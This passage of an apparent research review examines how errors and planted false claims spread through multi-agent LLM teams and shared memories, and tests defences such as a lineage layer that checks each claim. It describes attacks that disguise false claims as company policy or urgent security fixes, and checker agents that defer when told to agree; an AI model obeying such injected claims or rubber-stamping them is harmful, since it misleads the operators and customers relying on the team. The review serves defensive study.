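Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to a top agent that receives several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. If so, the protection comes from duplicated work, and a hierarchy with a single subordinate would not provide that protection. The study also included only two systems for each structure, so differences between the systems may account for some of the gap.

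Zhou and colleagues tested a hierarchical team in which a supervisor delegated to one worker and received its evidence by a single route. When a message was damaged, this team succeeded in only 3.2% of runs, and a chain succeeded in 3.3%. Their flat team, which was the same chain with an extra link carrying the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision, succeeded in 53.0%. This ranking of team types looks like the reverse of Huang and colleagues' result, but in both experiments the teams that coped best gave the final agent a second source.

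The 53% overstates the benefit of the extra link, however. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment disrupted the handover of evidence, the step for which the flat team had a second route. When the researchers instead dropped the original request to the worker, the flat team did no better than the others, because no agent had produced any evidence to send by either route. Some runs with the right answer also counted as failures, since the test could require the expected evidence to have arrived as well. Even so, how the agents were connected mattered more than which language model they used. On a matched set of damaged runs, switching to the flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

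But extra routes and checks are forms of connection, so this evidence doesn't favour isolation as such. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they injected fifteen kinds of fault into three systems. MetaGPT passes work down a line of agents that play the roles in a software company. In Table-Critic, a judge agent checks answers about tables and sends bad ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents work through a task in conversation. For each fault, the researchers took the tasks a system normally solved and measured the share it could still solve.

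Faulty plans cut MetaGPT's score to as low as 43.8% because no later stage sent the work back, while Table-Critic stayed above 89%. When agents lost important information, MetaGPT came out ahead, keeping more than 90% of its successes because its agents could look up what was missing in a shared pool of messages. Camel had no such pool and kept about 67%. Each system worked on its own type of task, so direct comparisons are rough, but the result for lost information is hard to read as support for cutting agents off from one another.

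Jia and colleagues also tested agents that had separate jobs but no independent judgement. They instructed agents to accept another agent's output without checking it, then inserted errors. MetaGPT solved none of the tasks it had solved before. Table-Critic kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5's judge followed the bad instruction, whereas DeepSeek's often ignored it and raised objections. A checking agent therefore doesn't protect the system if it follows an instruction to agree.

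Older research on distributed computing distinguishes crashes, where a member of the system goes silent, from Byzantine faults, where it sends arbitrary or contradictory messages. Under the classic results, a system needs $2f+1$ members to reach agreement despite $f$ crashes, and $3f+1$ despite $f$ Byzantine faults. A mistaken language model keeps sending messages, so treating its errors like crashes, as Patel and colleagues do, seems optimistic. Somewhat encouragingly, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups against Byzantine faults and found language-model agents more reliable than traditional agents across several topologies. It also proposes giving more weight to messages from agents with higher measured confidence, which would help only if confident agents are usually right.

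### Independent work and independent information

The best evidence for loose coupling comes from ScaleMAS, a system that Qi, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and Harvard described in October 2026 in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. ScaleMAS gives every agent the whole task and no fixed role. An agent can publish a finding to a common store, search the store, or open a particular entry. It never messages another agent, assigns work or waits for a reply.

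Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested how a broken agent affects a group by adding one that failed at every step to seven healthy agents. The task was to find twenty contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. The group found 19.4% of them on average, both with and without the broken agent. DeLM, a rival system whose agents share a single context, fell below 1% when one member failed, although it had never scored above 7% on this task. The researchers suggest that the failure may have disrupted the step in which DeLM divides up the work.

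In another experiment, agents dropped out at random. Eight ScaleMAS agents that were each absent for four steps in every five solved 22.0% of a set of mathematical proofs, compared with 49.0% when all were always present. A single agent with the same absences solved 2.0%. A system that sent everything through a central coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed only one step in five.

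A supporter of pooling could fairly reply that ScaleMAS agents share everything they publish. They work independently, in that none needs another to finish, but each can build on what the others have found. The researchers tested the effect of this sharing by comparing four agents that shared a store with four that could each read only their own entries and four that had no store. The scores are percentages.

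| Four agents with | Web research | Mathematical proofs | Software repairs | Finding contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared store | 55.1 | 42.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| Private stores | 46.8 | 38.0 | 71.6 | 6.6 |
| No store | 38.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 8.1 |

Agents that read one another's entries scored between 3.4 and 8.4 points higher than agents with private stores. The agents did best when they worked independently but shared information, so the results support only part of the case for independence.

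But the broken agent published nothing. The experiment shows that the group can ignore a member that has stopped, but it didn't test how far plausible mistakes would spread if a member kept publishing them. The shop's refund agents have the same design. Each serves its own customers, so nine could carry on if the tenth crashed, but the false claim in Monday's note still misled all ten.

ScaleMAS has a partial defence, since its search favours entries that other agents have cited. On the web-research task, entries that named a document known to hold the answer received about twice as many citations from other agents as entries that named other documents. Without this preference, the score of eight agents fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. But every agent in a group ran on the same model, so a mistake that the model tends to make could collect citations just as a true finding does.

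Whether agents should read each other's work probably depends on their task. In the web-research task, the evidence was scattered over many documents. With eight agents, 24% of the correct answers relied on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. Isolated agents would have missed those answers. But voting is useful only to the extent that the voters' errors differ, so agents checking a refund decision should reach their own verdicts before they see anyone else's.

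### Why not use one agent?

Some developers argue against teams altogether. In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". He imagined two agents splitting the job of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. A third agent then has to combine the two.

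Yan argues that every action carries unwritten decisions, such as a visual style or the way an object moves. An agent that receives only a summary of its task can't see the other agents' decisions and will make conflicting ones. Sending it their full records helps, but agents working at the same time still can't see what the others are about to do. He therefore recommends one agent that takes every step in order with the whole history in its context, and a separate model to compress that history when it grows too long.

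This is an argument for tight coupling, taken so far that only one agent remains. Its supporters, like those of loose coupling, distrust handoffs. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, a review of the field, the software researcher Meiklejohn (2026) agrees that teams had proved the wrong tool for focused coding. He also describes a benchmark called Silo-Bench, in which each agent held part of the information needed to solve a problem. Across 1,620 experiments, the agents exchanged the right information but systematically failed to combine it into correct answers. If that is typical, sending fuller records will not always be enough for agents to complete a divided task.

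Other evidence in the same review fits Yan's diagnosis less well. A study of more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems sorted their failures into fourteen types. Agents withholding information accounted for 0.85% of failures, and loss of conversation history for 2.8%. The most common type, at 15.7%, was repeating steps already taken, which a single agent can also do. But conflicts over unstated decisions could easily be counted under other types, such as mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which made up 13.2% of failures.

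ScaleMAS's good results on software repairs don't refute Yan either, because its agents never divided a repair into parts. Each worked on the whole problem and could consult the others' findings, so no agent had to combine mismatched parts made by different agents. This uses more computing than a single agent, but it gives the agents a chance to catch one another's mistakes. A single agent that handles all ten steps of a refund loses no context between them, but if it misreads the policy at step two, no other agent is there to notice.

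## The case for sharing only what has been checked

A second agent can catch a misread policy only if it compares the claim with the policy. On the middle view, agents keep sharing messages and lessons, but a person or program makes that comparison before other agents rely on what was shared. The main argument for this is that one check protects many readers. If a supervisor had taken a minute to check Monday's refund note against the policy, none of the ten agents would have had to question it on Tuesday. Without that check, each agent has to catch the error on its own, and any of them could miss it.

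The evidence on pooling and independence also supports sharing only what has been checked. On Mind2Web, ShareMem's shared pool lost nearly all its advantage when agents' own attempts replaced human demonstrations, so the quality of the pool's contents mattered a great deal. But isolating the ScaleMAS agents from one another would have hurt their results too, because some of their correct answers relied on documents that only other agents had opened.

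### How a lineage layer checks a message

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, called a lineage layer, that sits between agents and checks each message before delivering it. The program keeps a graph of claims that records who made each one, when, and which other claims support or contradict it. It treats every new claim as untrusted, whichever agent wrote it. It confirms a claim only if the claim follows from confirmed claims or a designated checking tool finds evidence for it.

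Suppose a refund agent writes to another: "Order 4417 is forty days old, the courier held the parcel for two weeks, and refunds after thirty days are fine if the customer asks." The graph already contains the order record and the shop's refund policy as confirmed claims. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the experiments, splits the message into three claims. A much smaller model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then compares each claim with the confirmed ones.

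The order's age follows from the order record, so the layer marks that claim as supported. The graph contains nothing about the courier, so that claim is unknown. The last claim contradicts the thirty-day policy.

A single contradicted claim stops the whole message. The layer returns it to the agent that wrote it, along with the rejected claim, the policy it conflicts with and an instruction to rewrite. The agent might then write that a supervisor approved this one refund because the courier was late, which is what happened. The layer checks the new version the same way. After a set number of failed attempts, it drops the contradicted claim and delivers the rest so the agents don't get stuck.

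The operator chooses one of three policies for unknown claims, called Speed, Balanced and Strict in the experiments. Under Speed, which needs the least computation, the layer delivers them with a label saying they are uncertain. Under Balanced, it verifies unknown claims from agents in influential positions, such as one that combines the others' results, and labels the rest. Under Strict, it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer searches a knowledge base for evidence and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge that evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the layer delivers the claim with a label, even under Strict.

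### What the checks achieved and what they cost

Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested the layer on teams built with three common frameworks, MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (a mesh) and LangGraph (a star). The teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In each run, the researchers inserted one message containing a false claim. Some messages stated the claim plainly, some presented it as company policy, and others as an urgent security fix. The researchers counted a run as infected if the false claim ended up in the final result.

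| Policy | Runs not infected | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

In a related comparison, teams without protection avoided infection in 2.2% of runs, using about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run. Very roughly, Speed uses three times as many tokens as no protection, and Strict uses eight times as many. Going from Speed to Strict prevents about five more infections in every hundred runs but uses 2.7 times as many tokens.

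The averages somewhat overstate how well the layer works, because the plainly stated claims rarely infected a team even without protection. Against the disguised attacks alone, 86% of runs stayed uninfected under Speed, 90% under Balanced and 93% under Strict. LangGraph had the worst results. When the false claim was disguised as company policy, only 58.3% of runs stayed uninfected under Speed. When it was disguised as a security fix, the figure was 76.7% under all three policies, so the extra verification made no difference.

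Verification helped most in data analysis, where 98.9% of runs stayed uninfected under Strict and 83.1% under Speed. On general-knowledge questions, Speed did slightly better (92.8% against 89.4% for Strict), perhaps because the verifier sometimes confirmed a false claim.

Most of the protection seems to come from blocking. When the researchers turned off the layer's blocking but kept the rest of the Strict policy, only 3.1% of runs escaped infection. This suggests that Speed succeeded mainly because the false claims contradicted something already confirmed, and that its uncertainty labels contributed little. A false claim about something new would probably be much harder to stop, because it would contradict nothing in the graph.

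A check can also keep out useful information. Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured this loss only by counting usable results, and by that count, checking individual claims worked far better than checking whole messages. AGrail, a rival safeguard that replaces an unsafe message with a placeholder, kept 79% of runs uninfected, but only 11% of runs produced a usable, uninfected result. With the lineage layer, agents that lost one claim could still use the rest of the message.

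The count of usable results doesn't show how many true claims the layer delayed, but a small side test gives some idea. The researchers ran the layer's comparison model on claims that people had already labelled. The reported percentages fit a set of 52 claims, eight of them supported by the evidence. The model immediately approved four of those eight and wrongly approved one of the other 44.

### Deleting a lesson and what came from it

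The lineage layer acts mainly before a message arrives. A shared memory also needs a way to handle entries that prove wrong after they are stored, and any lessons agents derived from them.

Suppose that after Monday's note the refund agents wrote two more. On Tuesday, one wrote, "Don't check why a request is late, because the reason doesn't affect the refund." On Wednesday, another wrote, "Refunds after thirty days need a manual payment, because the payment system rejects automatic ones." Tuesday's lesson depends entirely on Monday's note. The second agent learned Wednesday's lesson only because it was following the bad rule, but its evidence was an error message from the payment system. That lesson is still true, and it is useful for the exceptions that supervisors approve.

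On Friday, the supervisor finds Monday's note and deletes it. The agents still have Tuesday's lesson, so they keep ignoring the reasons for late requests and may well write the bad rule again.

She could instead restore the copy of the memory saved on Sunday night. Reid and colleagues list rollback to the last known good state as a control for errors that spread. Rollback would remove all three notes, but also everything else the agents had learned that week. A more selective control in the same report is taint tracing, which tags each piece of data with its origin and passes the tag on to whatever an agent produces from it. The supervisor could then find everything derived from Monday's note. But Wednesday's lesson would carry the tag too, so deleting every tagged entry would lose the advice about manual payments.

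Following that advice requires a memory that records what each lesson rests on, as well as where it came from. AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stored the reasons for every belief in a reasoning system. A belief was "in" as long as at least one of its reasons held, and "out" otherwise. Removing a belief therefore also removed every belief that had no other support. When the system reached a contradiction, the program traced it back to the underlying assumptions and withdrew one of them.

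Doyle's program also disallowed circular support, so it could not keep two beliefs merely because each was a reason for the other. The refund memory had no such rule, so Tuesday's late refunds could count as support for the note that had caused them.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions that were enough to support it. If $L(b)$ is the label of belief $b$, and $A$ is the set of assumptions currently accepted, then $b$ holds when

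$$E \subseteq A \quad \text{for some } E \in L(b).$$

Let $n$ stand for Monday's note and $p$ for the payment system's error message. Tuesday's lesson has the label $\{\{n\}\}$ and Wednesday's has $\{\{p\}\}$. Taking $n$ out of $A$ removes Tuesday's lesson but not Wednesday's. If the shop later adopted Monday's rule as its policy, putting $n$ back would restore Tuesday's lesson without any new reasoning. The method also lets a program compare the consequences of different assumptions, although in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

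These systems relied on programs that reported every step of their reasoning. A language model writes a lesson after reading everything in its context, and nobody can be sure which entries influenced the lesson. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. A log of every entry the agent read will therefore include some that had no influence, and the agent may leave out real sources when asked to list them.

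Some memory systems use a simpler version of the idea. Capital One's *Scaling agent context with knowledge graphs on Snowflake* describes one that gives claims a confidence score and marks them as current, speculative or superseded. An agent can then avoid an outdated claim, but the label alone doesn't correct lessons that other agents have already derived from it. No form of rollback recovers refunds the shop has already paid.

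### Who may write and who approves

Reid and colleagues propose several general controls for agents that suit a shared memory well. One is separation of duties, familiar from human organisations, which means nobody can both start and approve a consequential action. In the shop, any agent could propose a lesson, but only a supervisor or a separate checker could add it to the memory that all ten agents read.

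This works only if each running agent has its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it. If all ten agents use one account, no one can tell from the log which of them wrote Monday's note, and an agent could approve its own proposal unnoticed. The report also recommends checking an agent's authority each time it takes a privileged action. Applied to memory, this check would stop an agent from writing lessons after the shop withdrew its permission mid-task.

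Entries also need a label that separates what an agent generated from what someone has verified, and agents should be told to give verified entries more weight. Reid and colleagues suggest that in the AI Village case, such a label would have shown that Claude Sonnet had made the empty contact-list file rather than found it.

They recommend rechecking facts, including confirmed claims, against outside sources from time to time. If the shop extended its refund period to forty-five days and nobody updated the graph, a lineage layer would send back correct claims because they contradicted the old policy.

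Approval should also apply to one fixed version of an entry. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a flaw that let people edit existing posts without logging in, so someone could change a post after others had vetted it. A shared memory can prevent this by keeping approved versions unchanged and treating every edit as a new proposal. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers of software tools sign each release cryptographically, so an agent can verify where a tool came from before using it. Lessons could be signed in the same way. Keeping the old versions also lets a supervisor undo an edit that turns out badly.

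Approval takes people's time, and one way to save some of it is to use reviews they already do. An August 2026 post on Snowflake's *Core Platform* blog describes a memory for coding agents that does this. When a programmer proposes a change to a company's software, colleagues usually comment on it before accepting it. Snowflake's system turns the comments on accepted changes into "Experience Cards" for the agents.

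The system ignores comments from bots, changes with fewer than three review comments, and changes of fewer than 50 or more than 5,000 lines. For each remaining change, a language model fills in a card with seven fixed fields, including the cause of the problem, the fix and how to test it. In a separate pass, it extracts up to three general principles from the reviewers' comments. The system stores the cards locally, with the user's approval. Agents don't have to decide during a task what to remember, a method Snowflake considers unreliable.

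Snowflake tested 48 cards from earlier code changes on 15 changes in which human reviewers had raised 71 concerns. With the cards, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 found 47.0% of the concerns, a gain of 7.8 percentage points, and the larger Opus 4.7 gained 4.6 points. These are the company's own figures, and the test favoured the cards. The agents could use them to add comments but not to withdraw any, so the score could hardly fall. The score also did not penalise wrong comments.

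The human reviewers had also judged the code rather than the cards. A language model turned their comments on one change into a general rule. Monday's agent left out the courier's delay at this same step. Someone would still need to read the rule to know whether it was right.

In another study, Snowflake looked through 253 coding sessions and kept a card only if a later session had run into the same problem. Its audited set contained 15 such cases. Checking for recurrence is an easy way to judge whether a lesson is worth storing, but it shows only that the problem is common, so the recorded solution could still be wrong.

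### When the check itself fails

A checker built on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors they do or, as Reid and colleagues warn, defer to them. In a lineage layer, a wrong approval could do lasting damage, because the layer uses confirmed claims to judge later ones. If the layer had confirmed Monday's rule before anyone entered the shop's policy, it could have rejected the correct policy as a contradiction. Even a good filter will let some false entries through, and these can build up as the memory grows.

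A different kind of check may help more than a different company's chatbot. In the test on labelled claims, GPT-4o-mini wrongly approved 20.5% of the unsupported ones, while the small specialised comparison model approved 2.3%. A larger version of the specialised model approved none and was the most accurate overall. For many facts, the checker can look up the answer, such as whether a supervisor agreed to a refund, in the approval log. General advice is harder to check, because no database records whether apologising first calms angry customers. The best check for a lesson like that is probably to try it with a few agents before giving it to the rest.

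Human review scales poorly. If ten agents each propose twenty lessons a day and each lesson takes three minutes to review, review takes ten hours a day. With a thousand agents, it would take a thousand hours. According to Reid and colleagues, overloaded reviewers start to trust the system's output and approve it by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

One proposal is to limit each reviewer's workload and, when work exceeds that limit, to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Operators can also insert known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people to review those that are unfamiliar, serious or hard to undo.

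That reduces the workload, but someone has to recognise the risky lessons, and Monday's note looked routine. The shop could sort lessons by what they allow agents to do, so that any lesson about paying out money goes to a person. The Balanced policy takes a similar shortcut by verifying unknown claims only when they come from influential agents. It came within two points of Strict on both safety measures while using little more than half the tokens.

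Claims that have been neither confirmed nor contradicted remain a problem. When one agent spots a new kind of payment fraud, for example, nothing already known confirms or contradicts its warning. Holding the warning back lets the fraud continue, but sharing unconfirmed warnings could also spread false alarms. Labeling them as unconfirmed only partly helps, because agents often follow a harmful memory even when told to treat it only as a reference.

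Whether a lesson can be shared before it is checked should depend on what would happen if it were wrong. A lesson that tells agents to hold suspicious payments for an hour could go out immediately, because a mistake would delay some customers' payments by an hour. A lesson that tells them to grant more refunds should wait, because the shop can't easily get the money back. Until someone confirms a lesson, agents also shouldn't use it as evidence for another one. The lineage layer applies a similar restriction by not checking new claims against unverified ones.

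## Do errors grow or shrink as they pass between agents?

A team of agents needs less checking if its members usually reject false claims from one another, because most errors will then disappear without it. But one error can spread to the whole team if agents usually believe and repeat what they read. Experiments have found both outcomes, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in where the error started and what the researchers counted.

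### A model of how a claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues based their lineage layer on a model much like those used for epidemics. The model tracks one false claim, such as "refunds after thirty days are fine", through a fixed team of agents. In every round, each agent reads the latest output of the agents linked to it and writes its own.

Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. An agent adopts a claim by stating it or relying on it, so quoting the claim to reject it doesn't count. The coverage, $S(t)$, is the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents, which is the expected share of the team that has adopted the claim.

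The spread depends on two numbers. The transmission probability, $\beta$, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate, $\delta$, is the chance that such an agent drops the claim in one round, whether by checking a source, correcting itself or forgetting.

Suppose agent $i$ doesn't hold the claim and reads the output of agent $j$. Agent $j$ holds the claim with probability $s_j$ and then passes it on with probability $\beta$, so it converts agent $i$ with probability $\beta s_j$ and fails to with probability $1-\beta s_j$. If agent $i$ reads several agents and their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

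$$f_i(t) = 1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr),$$

where $j$ runs over the agents that $i$ reads. At the next round, agent $i$ holds the claim if it already held it and didn't drop it, or if it didn't hold it and has just picked it up:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)f_i(t).$$

For five agents in a mesh, the researchers fitted $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. An agent that reads from one agent holding the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. The chance rises to 60% with two such agents and 84% with four.

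If one of the five agents starts with the claim, coverage is 20%. After one round, that agent still holds it with probability 97.5%, and each of the other four has a 37% chance of having picked it up. Coverage is now $(0.975 + 4 \times 0.37)/5 \approx 49\%$. In the second round, the four can also pass the claim to one another. Each now holds it with a probability of about 73%, and coverage reaches 78%.

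The fitted values came from a slightly different starting point, in which all five agents were equally likely to hold the claim. If each agent starts at 20%, the equation gives 41% after one round and 68% after two. The claim spreads more slowly but still reaches most of the team.

### When should a small error grow?

While few agents hold the claim, the equation has a simpler approximate form. Write $A$ for a table, or matrix, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{s}$ for the list of all the agents' probabilities. Then

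$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. Over many rounds this multiplies the claim's presence by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ each time, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the network. The claim grows if that factor is above 1, which means

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius measures how much a network multiplies what passes through it. If each agent sends one copy of a claim along every outgoing link for each copy it has, and keeps none, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. In a mesh of five agents, each copy becomes four every round, so the radius is 4. In a star with a hub and four workers, one copy at the hub becomes four, and the workers then send those four back. The number of copies therefore quadruples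 every two rounds, so the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, a copy moves along until it reaches the last agent, which has no one to send it to, so the radius is 0.

For the mesh, $\beta\rho(A)$ is $0.37 \times 4 = 1.48$, far above the recovery rate of 0.025. This gives a growth factor of 2.455, which matches the jump from 20% to 49% in the first round. Growth slows to a factor of about 1.6 in the second round because fewer agents are left to convert.

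The condition fails for a chain of five agents with strictly one-way links, described in the appendix to Xie, Zhu and colleagues' paper. The chain's spectral radius is 0, so $\beta\rho(A)$ is also 0 and can't exceed the fitted recovery rate of 0.005. Under the condition, a small error should fade, but coverage reached 92% in the experiment.

The spread equation itself works well for the chain. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.92 and the claim starting at the first agent, it gives coverage of 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over four rounds. The condition, however, describes the long run. The claim does fade eventually, because nobody in a one-way chain can convince the first agent again after it drops the claim. But at a recovery rate of 0.5% a round, the first agent reaches an even chance of dropping it only after about 138 rounds, and a team of five usually finishes its work long before that.

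The condition can also mislead in the other direction, because a team can meet it while errors spread slowly. With the lineage layer switched on, $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$ in all four settings for which the researchers published fitted values, but the growth factors were only 1.07 to 1.15 per round, and coverage ended between 4% and 18%. For a short job, the speed of growth and the number of rounds matter more than whether a team is above the threshold. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis and don't offer it as a calibrated forecast.

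### What the fitted numbers leave out

The near-zero recovery rates are also weak evidence that agents fail to correct mistakes. To get a clean signal, Xie, Zhu and colleagues fitted the model to 20 runs per topology in which agents passed around a random codeword, and they counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact string. A codeword can't be false, so no agent had a reason to reject it. Once every agent in a run had repeated the codeword, the researchers recorded full coverage for all remaining rounds, so they didn't count any later recovery.

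The equation was less accurate when fitted to runs with actual false claims. Its predictions typically missed the observed coverage by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword. Results also differed between CrewAI and LangGraph, even though both used the same star topology. The false claim ended up in the final result in 42% of runs with CrewAI and in nearly all runs with LangGraph. The fitted transmission probability was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, so the way a framework routes and words its messages can matter as much as its topology.

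The equation also leaves out correction by other agents. An agent drops a false claim with the same probability $\delta$ whether its neighbours all believe the claim or all know it is false. In the refund case, a colleague who had just read the thirty-day policy would have no effect on an agent that had already accepted Monday's note. Real agents can correct one another, so the model will tend to overstate how long errors last.

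### A planted error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six common software frameworks and gave one agent in each team an outdated notice saying that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, the whole team ended up using the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of the team did.

In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, it reached everyone once the hub passed it on, and in meshes it reached everyone within three steps. Some teams had a reviewer or quality-control agent, but that alone didn't reliably stop the spread.

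These results need careful interpretation because the researchers wrote the notice into the first agent's instructions. An agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions, and the other agents couldn't have known from general knowledge where this particular data was kept. By contrast, plainly worded false claims sent as messages rarely reached the final result. The highest rate across the six frameworks was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematics, and the rate was close to zero in almost every other setting. The two tests used different claims and measures, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the way an error enters matters a great deal.

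The error's position also mattered. In the two star frameworks, an error at the hub, or supervisor, infected 100% of the team, while an error at a worker infected an average of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Both rates are below the 25% that would result if only the affected worker in a team of four had used the notice. In many runs, the worker may never have repeated the notice, perhaps because the supervisor gave it nothing to do.

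The spread equation doesn't explain a gap this large. With the values fitted to the star, $\beta = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0$, an error that begins at one worker in a team of four reaches coverage of 42%, 70% and 88% after one, two and three rounds. The equation uses the same transmission probability in both directions, but a real worker is probably more likely to adopt its supervisor's error than the supervisor is to adopt the worker's.

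That would fit with Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchical teams coped best with a faulty agent. But a hierarchy doesn't offer that protection if the agent at the top is wrong. In the shop, Monday's note came from an ordinary agent but went into a memory that all ten agents consulted, so it could reach roughly as many agents as an error at a hub.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as a job goes on, since later work builds on them. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced one round of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The measure counts only what the agents wrote before the correction arrived, so it shows how much there was to clean up but not whether the agents resisted a late correction.

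### Errors that agents make by themselves

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own. It ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

The researchers split every answer into single claims and compared these with reference facts. They combined the comparison with a language model's judgement to score each answer for hallucination from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

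This fall in score is weaker evidence that agents correct one another's errors than it first appears, because the last agent was also a different language model. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole study, 0.417564, exactly matches the average for first agents, and the average for Meta's LLaMA-3-70B, 0.272413, exactly matches the average for third agents. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA always went third. If LLaMA writes answers that score better (lower), the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected anything.

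A further test with the three models in all six possible orders helps to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, about 0.09 better than its usual score when it went first. Somewhat more than half of the original improvement therefore seems to come from working on earlier answers, and the rest from ending with LLaMA. Some of the improvement may not require a second agent, since a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for one that answered once.

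It is also unclear how well the score tracks false statements. One part of the scoring gives the worst possible mark to any claim that isn't similar enough to a reference fact, so an agent can improve the score by cutting an unusual but true detail. Jamshidi and colleagues measured factual accuracy separately and found that it fell slightly, from 0.789 at the first agent to 0.769 at the third. A single agent working alone scored 0.792, slightly better than the chain of three, and one that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.815.

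Following individual claims from one agent to the next gives a better idea of what happened.

| What the next agent did | Share of tracked claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Made a false claim milder | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

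Agents corrected false claims far more often than they made them worse. But more than a quarter of the tracked claims were false and either stayed as bad or got worse. The deletions help explain why the hallucination score improved while accuracy fell. The same automated scoring categorized the claims, so the percentages depend on how accurate that scoring was.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Xie, Zhu and colleagues followed one claim and counted how many agents adopted it, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in each answer. Suppose the first agent makes ten false claims, and the other agents correct nine but all accept the tenth. The average improves greatly even though the tenth claim has spread to every agent, so both studies could be right about the same team.

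The origin of the error probably matters even more. A language model has read a lot about photosynthesis during training, so it can check another agent's mistaken claim about it against what it learned. It couldn't have learned from training whether one company's data source moved last week. On this account, errors shrink when the next agent has its own way to check them and otherwise persist, whether or not somebody planted them.

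A direct test would plant errors of both kinds in the same chains. Jamshidi and colleagues list runs with planted errors among their experiments but give no results for them. Their results by topic offer a little support. Hallucination scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, where the facts are well established and easy to check, and highest for black holes and the Roman Empire. But these scores cover whole answers and don't show separately how often agents corrected each other.

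If this explanation is right, errors in shared lessons are likely to persist, because companies want agents to share what a model can't know from its training, such as how a payment system behaves or when a supervisor grants exceptions. The refund agents had been trained on plenty of text about refunds in general, but only the shop's own policy or records could have shown them that the note was wrong.

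### What does "17 times" measure?

A much-quoted figure suggests that errors grow. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine language models, testing 260 configurations in total. They used the same tools and prompts for all of them and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets.

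The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a centrally coordinated team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning in a version of Minecraft, independent agents lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Results on the other four benchmarks ranged from a 35% loss to a 9% gain.

Judging by the execution records, much of this seems to have had little to do with false claims passing between agents. For the financial questions, several agents could search different sources at once. But in the planning game, a single agent could build a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see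 the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages.

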